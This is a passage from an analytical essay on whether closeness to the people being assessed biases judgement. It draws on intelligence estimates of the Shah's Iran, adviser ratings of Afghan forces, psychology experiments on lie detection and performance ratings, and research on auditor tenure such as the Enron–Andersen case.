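The few opposition figures whom American officials did meet were mostly modern, secular politicians. According to Devlin and Jervis, the CIA knew so few others that when the streets went quiet for a fortnight, its analysts couldn't tell whether the opposition had planned nothing or had called a demonstration that nobody attended, which would have been a sign of weakness. They also didn't know how well organised the movement was, or whether moderate clerics could risk making a deal with the Shah if Khomeini denounced it. The analysts didn't know what Khomeini was saying in his recorded sermons, which were circulating inside Iran.

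Contact with opposition leaders would not have revealed how many ordinary Iranians would join them, because the leaders were guessing too. When riots broke out in Tabriz in February 1978, members of the National Front, the main secular opposition group, seemed as surprised as everyone else. Devlin and Jervis thought it would have been more useful to talk to a wide range of people outside both the government and the opposition's leadership.

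The American consulates outside Tehran dealt daily with Iranians from well beyond the elite, and their reports were generally gloomier than the embassy's. In May 1978 the consul in Shiraz wrote that "anti-Shah sentiment runs deep and broad in Iranian society". The embassy told Washington that it did not share the alarming views of the consul in Tabriz, and in late October it still thought that a "silent majority" wanted to keep the Shah, though perhaps with less power.

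The comparison between the consuls and the embassy resembles the one between intelligence officer A and his Mossad colleagues in Beirut, since the consuls and the embassy worked for the same government in the same country. The consuls had less contact with the Shah and more with other Iranians, and their judgements were more accurate. Devlin and Jervis suggest other explanations, however. The consuls may already have been pessimists, their cities may have been more rebellious than the capital, and American policy may have influenced them less.

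### Errors that a stranger would also have made

Jervis gave more weight to ordinary mistakes of reasoning. The analysts expected the Shah to use massive force if his throne was really in danger. Because he had not done so, they concluded that it wasn't in danger. But he would also have held back if he was unwilling or unable to use such force. Only a crisis so severe that a warning would come too late could prove the analysts' belief wrong. They also expected the opposition to split, and that belief was similarly hard to disprove, because an opposition that was united today could always split tomorrow.

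None of this required affection for the Shah. Devlin and Jervis note that most observers outside the government also expected him to crack down. They found no published article by an academic or journalist who expected him to fall by early 1979, although some thought he was weak. If closeness to the Shah had been the main cause of the misjudgement, people who had no dealings with him should have judged his prospects much better.

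Some of the best evidence against the favourable view came from closeness to the Shah. The American ambassador, William Sullivan, saw him often enough to notice when he changed. On 8 May 1978 Sullivan reported that the Shah seemed "tired and depressed, almost listless", which he had not seen in his ten months in the job. In September he wrote that the Shah had been playing a "Hamlet-like role". A man in that condition might well never order a massacre to save himself. Analysts in Washington passed these observations on to their readers, but wrote no paper on whether the Shah would use force. They also never pointed out that the embassy was urging him to keep liberalising while they expected him to do the opposite. Jervis said they were startled when he asked about the discrepancy, which they had not noticed.

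Devlin and Jervis looked for signs that support for the Shah had biased the analysis, and their comparisons mostly suggested that it had not. The State Department's intelligence bureau was more doubtful about the Shah than the CIA was, although its closer ties to American policy should have made it more favourable. Footnotes from the House study, in the Center for Israel Education's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*, show the difference in two daily bulletins. In January 1978 the bureau's Morning Summary reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963. In September the CIA's National Intelligence Daily was still stressing that the Shah and his army could handle the situation. But the bureau hadn't been pessimistic for long. Byrne quotes a report it wrote two years before the Shah fled, predicting "relatively clear sailing until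 at least the mid-1980s".

The post-mortem did not clear the analysts completely. People who thought the Shah was good for Iran also tended to think that he was strong and that America should support him, and each belief made the others more comfortable to hold. Most of those who expected him to fall disliked him, so analysts could dismiss their warnings as wishful thinking, much as Shamir dismissed Zipori's. Devlin and Jervis could not rule out that American policy had made it "a bit harder" to see how precarious the Shah's position was, and "a bit" seems about right. Dependence on access probably helps explain why the CIA had so little evidence about the Shah's opponents, but it is a much weaker explanation for why analysts drew such confident conclusions from the evidence they had.

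### The Israelis in Tehran

Israel was also close to the Shah, so its record could show whether closeness was the problem, but historians and former officials disagree about that record. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *Forecasting a Hurricane* (2013), argues that Israel estimated the revolution correctly and the United States did not, mainly because Israel's representatives knew the language, history and culture and could talk to local people. Shmuel Bar, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), says that the American, British, French and Israeli services were all surprised because they had relied on the intelligence and instincts of the Shah's regime. In The Forward's *The Mideast Uncertainty Principle*, an Israeli intelligence analyst from that time calls the revolution "a numbing intelligence failure" and recalls being pleased with himself if he could explain to Israel's leaders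 what had happened that day.

These accounts may describe different Israelis. Uri Lubrani, Israel's envoy in Tehran, became known for warning that the Shah would fall. In his forecast in *Seven Black Swans*, he expected this within about five years but admitted that he had no objective data for the figure. The Shah fled eight months later. An envoy who understood the country could have been broadly right while his colleagues at headquarters were surprised. If Bar-Joseph is correct, closeness to Iranians in general helped, but the Americans had spent their time with the Shah and his court.

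### How advisers graded Afghan units

American advisers in Afghanistan lived on the same bases as Afghan soldiers and police, trained them and went on operations with them. The same advisers also reported to their own commanders on how good those forces were. Progress in building the forces determined when American troops could go home. The United States had spent nearly $90 billion on them by the time the Afghan government fell in August 2021.

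From 2005 the coalition rated Afghan units by capability milestone (CM). Mentors attached to a unit reported regularly on its staffing, equipment and training, and the coalition's headquarters used these reports to grade it. The grades ranged from CM4, for a unit that existed but could not yet do its main job, to CM1, for one that could, although it might still need specified kinds of help from foreign forces. Officials counted the units at each level and presented the totals as a measure of progress.

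The ratings largely measured supplies. A battalion could improve its rating by receiving trucks, rifles and recruits, even if the trucks soon broke down and the recruits went home. The ratings could not show whether a unit would fight without American aircraft overhead, because hardly any unit had to.

Congress had created an outside critic in 2008, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). In June 2010 SIGAR published an audit of the ratings, *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments*. The audit found the ratings unreliable and inconsistent, and concluded they had overstated what Afghan units could do. Top-rated units had not shown they could keep operating independently, and some had regressed after reaching that rating. When the auditors asked to visit Baghlan-e Jadid, a police district that had earned a CM1 rating, officials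 told them it was too dangerous and that the police force there barely functioned any more.

The audit also found that some Afghan commanders had an incentive to look less capable than they were, because they feared that with a top rating they would lose their mentors and the supplies that came with them. This should have lowered the ratings, but SIGAR still found them too high overall. It had little evidence of how much too high they were, because its auditors could visit only a few units.

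While the audit was under way, the coalition replaced the CM ratings with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool (CUAT). Advisers, or the foreign unit that worked alongside an Afghan one, filled in a form that combined counts of people and equipment with written opinions on things like leadership. Units were now graded by how much help they needed, on a scale that ran from "established" through "developing" and "effective" to "independent". This addressed one of SIGAR's complaints, because advisers could now record that a fully equipped battalion had an incompetent commander. But it also made the grade depend more on the judgement of people whose job was to improve the unit. Afghan units that had no foreign partner or adviser often received no grade.

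In August 2011 the coalition renamed its top grade for Afghan units "independent with advisors". The number of units with that grade rose, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2012 that this was partly due to the new definition. An outsider who read only the totals would have overestimated how fast the Afghans were improving.

In 2013 the coalition replaced the CUAT with reports on larger formations, which gave SIGAR less information about individual battalions. In later years the military classified or withheld most of its assessments of Afghan capability. John Sopko, who headed SIGAR, complained in July 2021 that the military had kept changing its standards to make success easier to show, and had finally classified the assessment tool when it could not show success even that way.

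### Whether the advisers believed their ratings

The advisers' short tours and their interest in showing progress probably explain the high ratings better than comradeship does. Most advisers served in Afghanistan for a year or less, and each had a strong interest in showing that his unit had improved in that time. A new adviser might begin by reporting that the unit was in poor shape and finish by reporting that it was much better, and his replacement could then do the same. SIGAR often criticised the military for replacing advisers just as they were beginning to understand their work. Experimenters have measured leniency towards familiar colleagues, but few advisers had the years of friendship that the Mossad's officers had with the Phalangists.

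A stake in the partner's success would explain this pattern better than liking the partner would, but dishonesty could explain it too. Sopko told Congress in January 2020 that the system had given people an incentive to lie, and officials SIGAR interviewed for its studies of the war described pressure to present good news. An adviser who knows that his battalion is useless but grades it "effective" to protect his career isn't showing familiarity bias. SIGAR could show that the ratings were too high, but nobody knows how many of the raters believed them.

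Inspectors from outside the training mission might have helped to settle this by visiting a random sample of battalions and grading them on the same form. The difference between their grades and the advisers' would have measured the advisers' error. SIGAR could also have compared advisers at the start and end of their tours. The coalition never ran such a check on a large scale, perhaps because moving inspectors around Afghanistan was dangerous and expensive.

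### Whether the outsiders were more accurate

Intelligence agencies in Washington were usually gloomier than the military command. In December 2011 they completed a secret national estimate, the joint judgement of all the agencies. According to the Los Angeles Times, it warned that the security gains from President Obama's troop increase might not last, because of corruption, weak government and the Taliban's havens in Pakistan. The commander in Afghanistan, General John Allen, his superiors and the ambassador in Kabul, Ryan Crocker, attached a written dissent. Military officials thought the estimate understated recent progress and made doubtful assumptions about the support Afghans would receive after 2014.

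Later events supported the agencies' estimate. The Taliban gained ground after most foreign troops left in 2014, and briefly captured Kunduz in 2015. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the estimate and the commanders' dissent partly disagreed about what Washington would do. If the United States had kept more troops in the country, the commanders' forecast might have looked better even with the same Afghan army.

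In 2021 the agencies correctly forecast that the Taliban would gain ground but underestimated how fast. In the spring, press reports said the agencies expected the Taliban to control most of the country within two to three years if American troops left without a political settlement. By June the forecast had shortened to as little as six months after the withdrawal, and in August some officials spoke of 90 days. Kabul fell on 15 August, before the withdrawal was complete. In a piece published by RUSI, Shapira concluded that intelligence assessments "might have been more accurate than policy ones", and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

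Oren gives diplomats more credit. He says it is "surely not a coincidence" that a warning of rapid collapse came from the State Department and not from military officers. About two dozen Kabul embassy staff sent the warning on 13 July 2021, through a channel that lets diplomats dissent from official policy. They said Afghan forces could collapse soon after American troops left, and asked for an evacuation to begin by 1 August. They were closer to the truth than most people in Washington, but the Taliban had already taken scores of districts by then, so the trend was plain to see. The diplomats also worked with Afghan colleagues in Kabul every day, and they had to use the dissent channel because the embassy as a whole had not adopted their view.

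Oren also draws too sharp a contrast with military officers. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress in September 2021 that he had expected a full withdrawal to lead to the collapse of the Afghan forces and eventually of the government. He had recommended keeping 2,500 troops there. McKenzie was right and may have been sincere. But while a commander who wants to show that his mission is working has reason to praise the local army, one who wants the mission to continue has reason to stress how badly that army would do without it. A stake in the training mission therefore did not always push officers towards optimism.

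Officers also argued that they had been too far from Afghan units to judge them. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told the same hearing that once the military had withdrawn its advisers from those units, it could count trucks and guns from space but could not judge leadership or the will to fight. His argument was convenient for the military, which had misjudged the units for years while the advisers were still with them, but satellites and intercepted calls do not show whether soldiers trust their officers.

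SIGAR's later work complicates the comparison further. In an interim report in 2022 and in *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), it named the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors as the most important cause of the collapse. The Afghan army depended on American air support and on contractors who repaired its aircraft, and morale fell when soldiers saw that they were losing both. A battalion that advisers graded "effective with advisors" in 2012 may have deserved the grade, in which case the worst mistake was to treat it as evidence of how the battalion would perform without them.

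### Ukraine, and who should do the assessing

Six months after Kabul fell, American officials made the opposite mistake and underestimated a partner. American soldiers had trained Ukrainian troops since 2015, but when Russia invaded in February 2022, officials in Washington expected Kyiv to fall quickly. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told senators that he had questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight because he thought they were less ready than they should be. He called this a bad assessment on his part.

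Ukraine shows that cooperation does not always lead to overestimation, but it does not rule out an effect of closeness. Shapira observes in his RUSI commentary that the Americans also overestimated Russia. That could have led them to expect a Ukrainian defeat even if they had judged Ukraine's army fairly. The pessimistic forecasters were also mostly officials in Washington, not the trainers who knew Ukrainian soldiers, so the error may have come from distance. The recent collapse in Afghanistan may also have made officials wary of vouching for another army that America had trained.

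The will to fight is hard to judge in any case. Besides the Afghan army, Shapira cites overestimates of the Iraqi forces that faced Islamic State in 2014 and of the Israeli army on the eve of the 1973 war. He thinks that misunderstanding another country's military culture can lead assessors to overestimate or underestimate its forces. Marking every partner down would have made assessments of Afghanistan more accurate, but it would have worsened the underestimate of Ukraine.

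These cases affect how we should judge Shapira's two positions on whether intelligence agencies should assess partners. Leaving the job to policy staff would hardly have produced a more neutral view of the Afghan army, because they had as much at stake in it as anyone. It would also have excluded some of the main sceptics from the assessment.

Shapira prefers a joint estimate, which would keep the sceptics involved. Among the methods he recommends for it is back-casting, in which people imagine that an event has already happened and explain how. This would have suited Iran particularly well. Devlin and Jervis found that in the period they studied, the CIA's analysts wrote no paper mainly about whether anyone could overthrow the regime. An analyst asked in June 1978 to imagine that the Shah had lost his throne, and to explain how, would soon have had to consider that the Shah might never order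 the crackdown everyone was counting on. Sullivan's report that the Shah was tired and listless had reached Washington the month before.

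## Experiments and workplace studies of judging someone familiar

The misjudgements in Lebanon, Iran and Afghanistan each had several possible causes, so they can't show how much of the error came from closeness. Psychologists and economists have studied more ordinary judgements, such as whether a boyfriend is lying or how well a call-centre worker does her job. They can collect many of these judgements and check them against the truth.

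### Measuring accuracy and bias together

People often talk as though a judge must be either accurate or biased, but one person can be both. The psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny set out a way to measure the two together in *The Truth and Bias Model of Judgment* (2011). They write a judgement as:

J = b0 + tT + bB + error

J is the judgement, T is the true value, and B is a biasing variable, meaning anything other than the truth that might affect the judgement, such as how many years the assessor has known the partner. The numbers t and b measure how strongly T and B affect J. If J and T are measured as distances from the average true value, b0 is how much too high or too low the assessor rates people on average.

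Suppose a café owner estimates how often her four suppliers deliver on time. The true figures are 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, which average 75%. For now, we leave out how long she has known them, and set b0 to 10 and t to 0.8. The worst supplier is 15 points below average, so her judgement of it is 10 + 0.8 × (−15) = −2. This means she estimates 73%, which is 2 points below the true average. Her estimates for the others are 81%, 89% and 97%.

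She ranks the suppliers perfectly but overrates them by 10 points on average. She can correctly tell her business partner which supplier to drop, but if he asks whether all four deliver on time at least 70% of the time, she will wrongly say yes. Her largest error, 13 points, is on the worst supplier, because a t below 1 means she sees the suppliers as more alike than they are.

If b is 2 points for each year of acquaintance, she rates a supplier she has known for eight years 12 points higher than one she has known for two, even though both deliver on time 70% of the time. That gap is familiarity bias if nothing else about the suppliers explains it, but her general lean of 10 points may not be.

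If she had known all her suppliers for eight years, nobody could estimate b, and any generosity that came from closeness would be included in b0. A historian of the Mossad's dealings with the Phalangists has much the same problem, because the officers' estimates of one close partner can't show how they would have rated a stranger.

In *Through the Eyes of Love* (2010), Garth Fletcher and Patrick Kerr combined many studies of how people judge their romantic partners and relationships. These judgements tracked the truth fairly well but were slightly too positive on average.

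### Lie detection between people who know each other

In *Deception Detection and Relationship Development* (1986), Steven McCornack and Malcolm Parks asked people in dating relationships to judge whether their partners were telling the truth. They proposed that as a relationship develops, people become more confident that they can detect each other's lies, and that this confidence makes them more inclined to presume honesty and so miss more lies. Psychologists call this tendency to presume honesty truth bias.

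Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 18 samples in *The Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in the Detection of Deception* (1997). People felt more confident when they had a closer relationship with the person they were judging, and confident people were more inclined to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true. But confidence had almost no relation to accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. This is reasonable evidence that closeness makes people confident and that confidence goes with trust, but much weaker evidence that closeness makes them worse overall at telling lies from truths.

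A loss of accuracy would be hard to detect because people are already poor at telling lies from truths. Street, a psychologist who reviewed research on lie detection, compares their success rate to a coin toss. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled results from more than 24,000 people and found that participants judged 54% of statements correctly, recognising 61% of truths but only 47% of lies.

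McCornack and Levine tested 107 unmarried couples and made some participants suspicious. Under certain conditions, this suspicion substantially improved their ability to detect a partner's lies. Perhaps some of them already knew their partners well enough to notice a lie but didn't look for one until prompted.

Truth bias isn't necessarily a mistake. Levine (2014) argues that people presume by default that others are basically honest, and that this is adaptive. In an experiment on a related idea, Street taught participants how well four behavioural cues predicted whether a speaker was truthful, then told them either that most people would lie or that most would tell the truth. Participants leaned towards what they had been told about people in general when the cues were uninformative, but relied on it little or not at all when the cues were informative. Similarly, someone who believes a colleague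 after ten years of honesty may be relying on what she already knows about him.

Whether this trust improves a wife's judgement depends on how often her husband lies. If half of his statements are lies, as is common in experiments, a stranger with the success rates that Bond and DePaulo found would judge 54% of his statements correctly. A wife who believes 78% of his true statements and catches 30% of his lies would also score 54%. If only one statement in twenty is a lie, her score rises to about 76% and the stranger's to about 60%.

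On ordinary days she is clearly the better judge of him, but she misses 70% of his lies, while the stranger misses 53%. This trade-off may be acceptable in a marriage where most lies are trivial. It is less acceptable for a bank examiner, because his employer mainly needs him to notice the rare bank that is hiding its losses.

### Supervisors in a call centre

Lie-detection experiments usually involve brief exchanges, and the lies seldom matter. Breuer, Nieken and Sliwka's *Social Ties and Subjective Performance Evaluations* (2010, published in a management journal in 2013) instead used a call-centre company's records, which contained supervisors' ratings of their employees and several more objective measures of the employees' performance. Those measures are close to T in West and Kenny's equation.

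The researchers measured closeness indirectly, by team size and by whether the supervisor had evaluated the employee before. They used team size because a supervisor with a small team can get to know each member better. Among employees with the same measured performance, those in smaller teams received higher ratings, and the researchers called this evidence strong. They found only "some evidence" that supervisors gave better ratings to people they had already evaluated.

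Breuer (2011) explains in *The Evaluation of Human Resource Management Practices* that she used fixed effects regressions, which essentially compare people or work units with themselves over time, so permanent differences between them can't produce the result. This is a considerable advantage over the historical cases. But even if the evidence that ratings rise is strong, the rise could be small, and a small rise might never change who gets promoted.

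The objective measures could also have been incomplete. A supervisor with five employees hears more of each one's calls than a supervisor with twenty, and may learn that someone is unusually good at calming angry customers. But better knowledge should lower some ratings as well as raise others, so it explains a general rise only if what the measures omit is mostly good.

The result for repeat evaluations is less certain. Employees who do badly in ways the company doesn't measure may leave before their supervisor can rate them again. A supervisor who has worked with someone for a year may also want to show that he has improved under her management, much as each American adviser in Afghanistan wanted to show that his battalion had. That stake in his success could raise her rating even if she didn't particularly like him.

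### Lenient ratings without closeness

Supervisors in many firms rate generously, so generous ratings alone are weak evidence of bias from familiarity. *The Complementary Use of Experiments and Field Data to Evaluate Management Practices* (Kampkötter and Sliwka, 2015) describes several companies that use five-point scales. The top two grades went to 82% of employees in an American service firm and 83% in a large Italian bank. Another firm recommended that managers assign one of the bottom two grades to up to 10% of employees, but fewer than 5% received the second-lowest grade and almost nobody received the lowest.

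Kusterer and Sliwka (2023), in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, found lenient ratings even between strangers who would never meet. They recruited 780 people online. Some were workers who typed text from hard-to-read images, and others were supervisors who rated the workers after seeing a random sample of their work. The researchers varied how much work the supervisors saw, whether the ratings determined the workers' bonuses, and whether supervisors earned more for accurate ratings.

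Their model, which builds on earlier work by Prendergast and Topel, divides a rating into the supervisor's best estimate of the worker's performance and an extra amount for leniency. In simplified notation:

leniency = c × (p + s) / (a + m)

Here c is how much the supervisor cares about the worker, p is the bonus the worker gets for each rating point, and s is the pleasure the worker takes in each point. In the denominator, a is the supervisor's wish to be accurate and m is her financial reward for accuracy. If the sum of a and m doubles, leniency halves. If p rises, leniency rises, provided the supervisor cares about the worker at all.

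The experiment mostly agreed with the model. Supervisors rated the same observed work higher when the worker's bonus depended on the rating, and they became less lenient when they earned money for accuracy. But supervisors who cared more about other people weren't more lenient. They spent more time on their ratings and were more accurate on average. The experiment looked at general concern for others, so it doesn't show what happens when a supervisor is fond of one particular worker. It suggests that sympathy can make an assessor more careful.

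Kusterer and Sliwka found that supervisors who saw more of someone's work gave ratings that followed performance more closely, as the model predicts, but found no sizeable change in leniency. In West and Kenny's terms, the extra information raised t (accuracy) and left b0 (leniency) about where it was. In the model, a supervisor should rely partly on what she observes and partly on how well workers usually perform. If random variation in single pieces of work is as large as the real differences between workers, one piece of work should get half the weight in her estimate, and four pieces should get four-fifths.

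Supervisors who give high ratings may also have better employees. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange's *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems* found that teams whose supervisors gave high ratings also performed better on objective measures. Treating every high rating as bias would have penalised some good managers. Breuer and her co-authors, like Frederiksen and his colleagues, partly avoided this problem by taking measured performance into account.

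The most direct later evidence on closeness goes against the call-centre result. *Optimistic and Positivity Biases in Employee Ratings* (Schmidt, Merkel and Torgler, 2015) examined ratings of players at a professional football club's academy. The ratings were too positive, especially when raters predicted players' performance instead of recalling it. The bias was larger when raters were more experienced and had more information about a player, but how close they were to the player made no significant difference.

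This result weakens the case that personal closeness makes ratings kinder, though it comes from one rather unusual workplace. Experience and information also tend to build up over years of contact, so a coach who had watched a boy train every week could have become too hopeful about him without being close to him.

### From couples and supervisors to institutions

The lie-detection results are the hardest to apply to institutions. People in those experiments usually judge whether someone is lying from how that person speaks and behaves, whereas an auditor can ask for bank records. An auditor who trusts a finance director too much is more likely to make a mistake by not asking for the records than by misreading the director's manner. McCornack and Parks's finding about confidence may therefore matter more for auditors than their finding about accuracy, because an auditor who feels sure she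 would notice a lie has less reason to check the documents.

Workplace ratings are a closer comparison, since they affect money and careers and the people involved have to keep working together. But supervisors have other aims besides informing their employer. According to the web page *Why do performance evaluations become biased*, Jasmijn Bol's study *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases* (2011) found that managers avoid harsh ratings partly because they don't want to damage personal bonds or go through the tiring work of justifying a low mark. It also found that lenient ratings had a positive effect on employees' later performance, perhaps because employees thought they were fair. Leniency may therefore be a sensible way for a supervisor to manage a team, but a bank examiner's lenient rating doesn't make a weak bank any stronger.

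Institutional assessors may be more or less biased than the people in these studies. Training, professional rules and the threat of a lawsuit give an auditor reasons to be accurate that a romantic partner doesn't have. But much more money may depend on an audit than on a rating in an online experiment, and accuracy is hard to reward when the truth may take years to emerge. Experiments that give people an auditor's role and field studies that check factory audits against second measurements come closer to these conditions.

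Institutions also combine several people's judgements, which removes some kinds of error but not others. If ten officers make independent, random errors in judging a militia, averaging their estimates partly cancels those errors. But if all ten rate the militia 10 points too high because they have spent years with it, the average will also be 10 points too high. Their agreement may make the agency more confident in that average.

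## Company auditors and their long-standing clients

An auditor checks a company's annual accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture under the accounting rules. Investors and lenders rely on that opinion, but the company pays for it, so the auditor is assessing its own client. A large company hires an audit firm, which puts one of its partners, the lead auditor, in charge. Companies often keep the same firm for decades because a new one has to learn the business, which takes up a lot of the finance staff's time. The existing firm also wants to keep the fees.

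Auditors leave much better records than intelligence services. Thousands of companies publish audited accounts every year, and in some countries the lead auditor signs by name, so researchers can compare long auditor-client relationships with short ones.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest audit firms, audited the energy company Enron from the 1980s until Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Enron had overstated its profits and hidden debts in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet, and Andersen had approved the accounts. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's Houston headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer had previously worked at Andersen.

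But Enron also paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000, and in February 2001 Andersen partners discussed the possibility that the fees would reach $100 million a year. An audit firm might be lenient for that much money even if it hardly knew the client. Carl Bass, one of Andersen's internal accounting specialists, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. His firm was earning the same fees, but he did not work with Enron's managers every day. His objections are only weak evidence that familiarity caused the leniency, because his career also depended on Enron much less than the lead auditor's did.

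Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act restricted the consulting that an audit firm could sell to a company it audited, and it required lead auditors to hand over each client after five years.

Andersen's auditors may not have thought of themselves as corrupt. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) proposed a theory of "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them.

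### Paying people to drop a partisan view

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people who have taken a side can then judge impartially. They recruited 112 people, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value, and then each wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see. The researchers asked the agents to be as impartial as possible in these valuations and paid them an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

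In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Most of them probably believed their valuations, since agents who only wanted to please their clients could have given them a flattering figure and then told the experimenter what they really thought. Some agents received a flat fee and others could earn more if their client did well, but this made no significant difference to the private figures.

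The agents knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but their valuations were about $4.2 million below the professors'. So an auditor who sincerely tries to correct for her own bias may correct for only a small part of it.

The researchers acknowledge a weakness: agents may have repeated their public figure to look consistent. People might well give up a chance of $3 to avoid contradicting themselves. But the researchers argue that working professionals would feel this pressure even more strongly, and that people often come to believe what they have said in public.

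The agents were also openly partisan, which auditors are not supposed to be. In another of the experiments, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American firms judged five difficult accounting cases, though nine of the auditors later withdrew their answers. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the others read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for an investor, even though the relationships were hypothetical. But the cases had no clear right answer, so the auditors working for an investor may have been too strict rather than the others too lenient.

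The remaining experiment tested closeness directly. Some agents never met their clients, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about home towns and hobbies. Moore and colleagues had predicted that the chat would increase bias, but the agents' private valuations did not differ significantly between the groups. Agents who never met their clients leaned about $1.4 million towards the client's interest, against $3.5 million for the rest, but with only 56 agents this difference could easily be chance. A few minutes of conversation is also very different from ten years of audits. The experiments provide good evidence that working for someone can bias a sincere judgement, but little evidence about what happens as the two get to know each other.

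### Identifying with the client

An auditor has to know a client well to audit it properly, so familiarity must have some benefit. In *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) tried to isolate the harmful part of familiarity by asking auditors how strongly they identified with a client. Those who identified more strongly were more willing to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment.

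Svanberg and Öhman (2015), in *Auditors' identification with their clients*, surveyed 141 auditors in Sweden who worked outside the four largest firms. Judging by their answers, those who identified more with a client were again more likely to give way to it. They were also more likely to cut corners in the audit, for example by accepting a manager's explanation without checking it.

Asking auditors how strongly they identify with a client is more informative than counting years, because two auditors who have each served a client for a decade may feel very differently about it. But auditors may identify most with clients whose accounts have always been honest, and it would be reasonable to challenge those clients less. The auditors also described both their feelings and their likely behaviour in the same survey, and people who like a client may answer both kinds of question generously.

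Auditors' identification with their profession may counteract their identification with the client. Bauer points out in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience* that, according to social identity theory, this works only if the professional identity comes readily to mind. Auditors who spend most of the year in the client's offices probably get few reminders of their professional identity.

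### Conflicting evidence on long tenure

If familiarity makes auditors lenient, accounts should get worse the longer an auditor stays. Most researchers have looked for this in accruals, which are the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. A company might record a sale in December although the customer won't pay until March. Many accruals rest on managers' estimates, so they are a convenient place to flatter the figures. Researchers predict a company's normal accruals from things like its growth in sales and its equipment, and call the remainder abnormal:

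abnormal accruals = (profit − operating cash flow) − predicted accruals

A company with a profit of $12 million and a cash flow of $7 million has accruals of $5 million. If the model predicts accruals of $3 million, the other $2 million is abnormal. That amount may be a sign of manipulation, or the company may just have had an unusual year.

Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), in *Exploring the Term of the Auditor-Client Relationship and the Quality of Earnings*, found that abnormal accruals, both those that raised profits and those that lowered them, were smaller when an audit firm had served a company for longer. Lennox (2014), in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, reviewed this research and concluded that most studies find no decline in quality as an audit firm's tenure lengthens. He describes a study in which Carcello and Nagy found that fraudulent reporting was more likely in an audit firm's first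 three years with a client, and no more likely after nine years.

Carey and Simnett (2006), in *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, found less reassuring results in Australia, where lead auditors sign by name. Lead auditors who had served a client for more than seven years were less likely to give a financially distressed company a going-concern opinion, which warns that the company may not survive. Auditors dislike giving these warnings because a bank may respond by calling in its loans, which can put the company out of business. Long-serving auditors' clients were also more likely to beat profit targets by a small margin, as one would expect if managers were adjusting the figures and nobody was stopping them. But their clients did not have significantly larger abnormal accruals.

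The American and Australian results don't necessarily conflict, because the American results concern the audit firm's tenure and the Australian results concern an individual auditor's. A firm can serve a company for thirty years with six different lead auditors, which would preserve much of its knowledge of the company while breaking up friendships. Jackson, Moldrich and Roebuck (2008), in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and audit quality*, found that going-concern warnings became more likely as the firm's tenure lengthened. However, this explanation doesn't fit a Taiwanese study that Lennox reviews, in which abnormal accruals fell with the lead auditor's tenure as well as the firm's.

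Fewer warnings are not always worse. A lead auditor who has known a struggling family company for eight years may know that a rich uncle has rescued it twice and will do so again, so she is right not to warn. Looking only at companies that later failed would help. Among companies that went bankrupt, auditors had more often failed to give a warning in the early years of a relationship than later, which suggests that a new auditor's ignorance can do more damage than a long-standing auditor's sympathy.

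### Which clients keep their auditors

All of these comparisons have a selection problem. According to Lennox, companies are more likely to change audit firms when they are manipulating their profits or looking for a more lenient opinion, and audit firms are more likely to resign from clients whose reporting is poor. New audit relationships would then involve a disproportionate number of such companies.

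This effect could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 companies manipulate their accounts, and that in a given year half of the manipulators and a tenth of the honest companies change auditor. The new auditors then have 10 manipulators among 18 clients, or 56%, while the auditors who stayed have 10 among 82, or 12%. A researcher who compared the two groups might conclude that long relationships improve accounts, although in this example they have no effect.

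Abnormal accruals add to the difficulty because they depend on the managers as well as the auditor. An honest finance director will produce good accounts even if the auditor is inattentive. Myers and her colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with long-serving auditors being more careful, less careful or no different.

Andersen's collapse offered a way around the selection problem because it forced all of the firm's clients to change auditors. In an article from the University of Florida (2018), Jeff Casterella, an accounting professor, cites research that found the clients' earnings quality improved after the change. This is consistent with familiarity bias, but the new auditors also had strong reason to be strict with Andersen's former clients, having just seen the firm destroyed over a bad client. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which came into force at about the same time, may also have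 contributed.

Singer and Zhang (described in CPA Practice Advisor, 2018) studied how long misstatements lasted before they came to light. In the first ten years of an auditor's relationship with a company, misstatements lasted longer as the auditor's tenure increased. Further years made no significant difference. Every company in the comparison had misstated its accounts, so the result can't arise simply because honest companies keep their auditors. It could still arise if the companies that were best at hiding misstatements also had less reason to change auditor.

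### Chinese audits before and after a forced change

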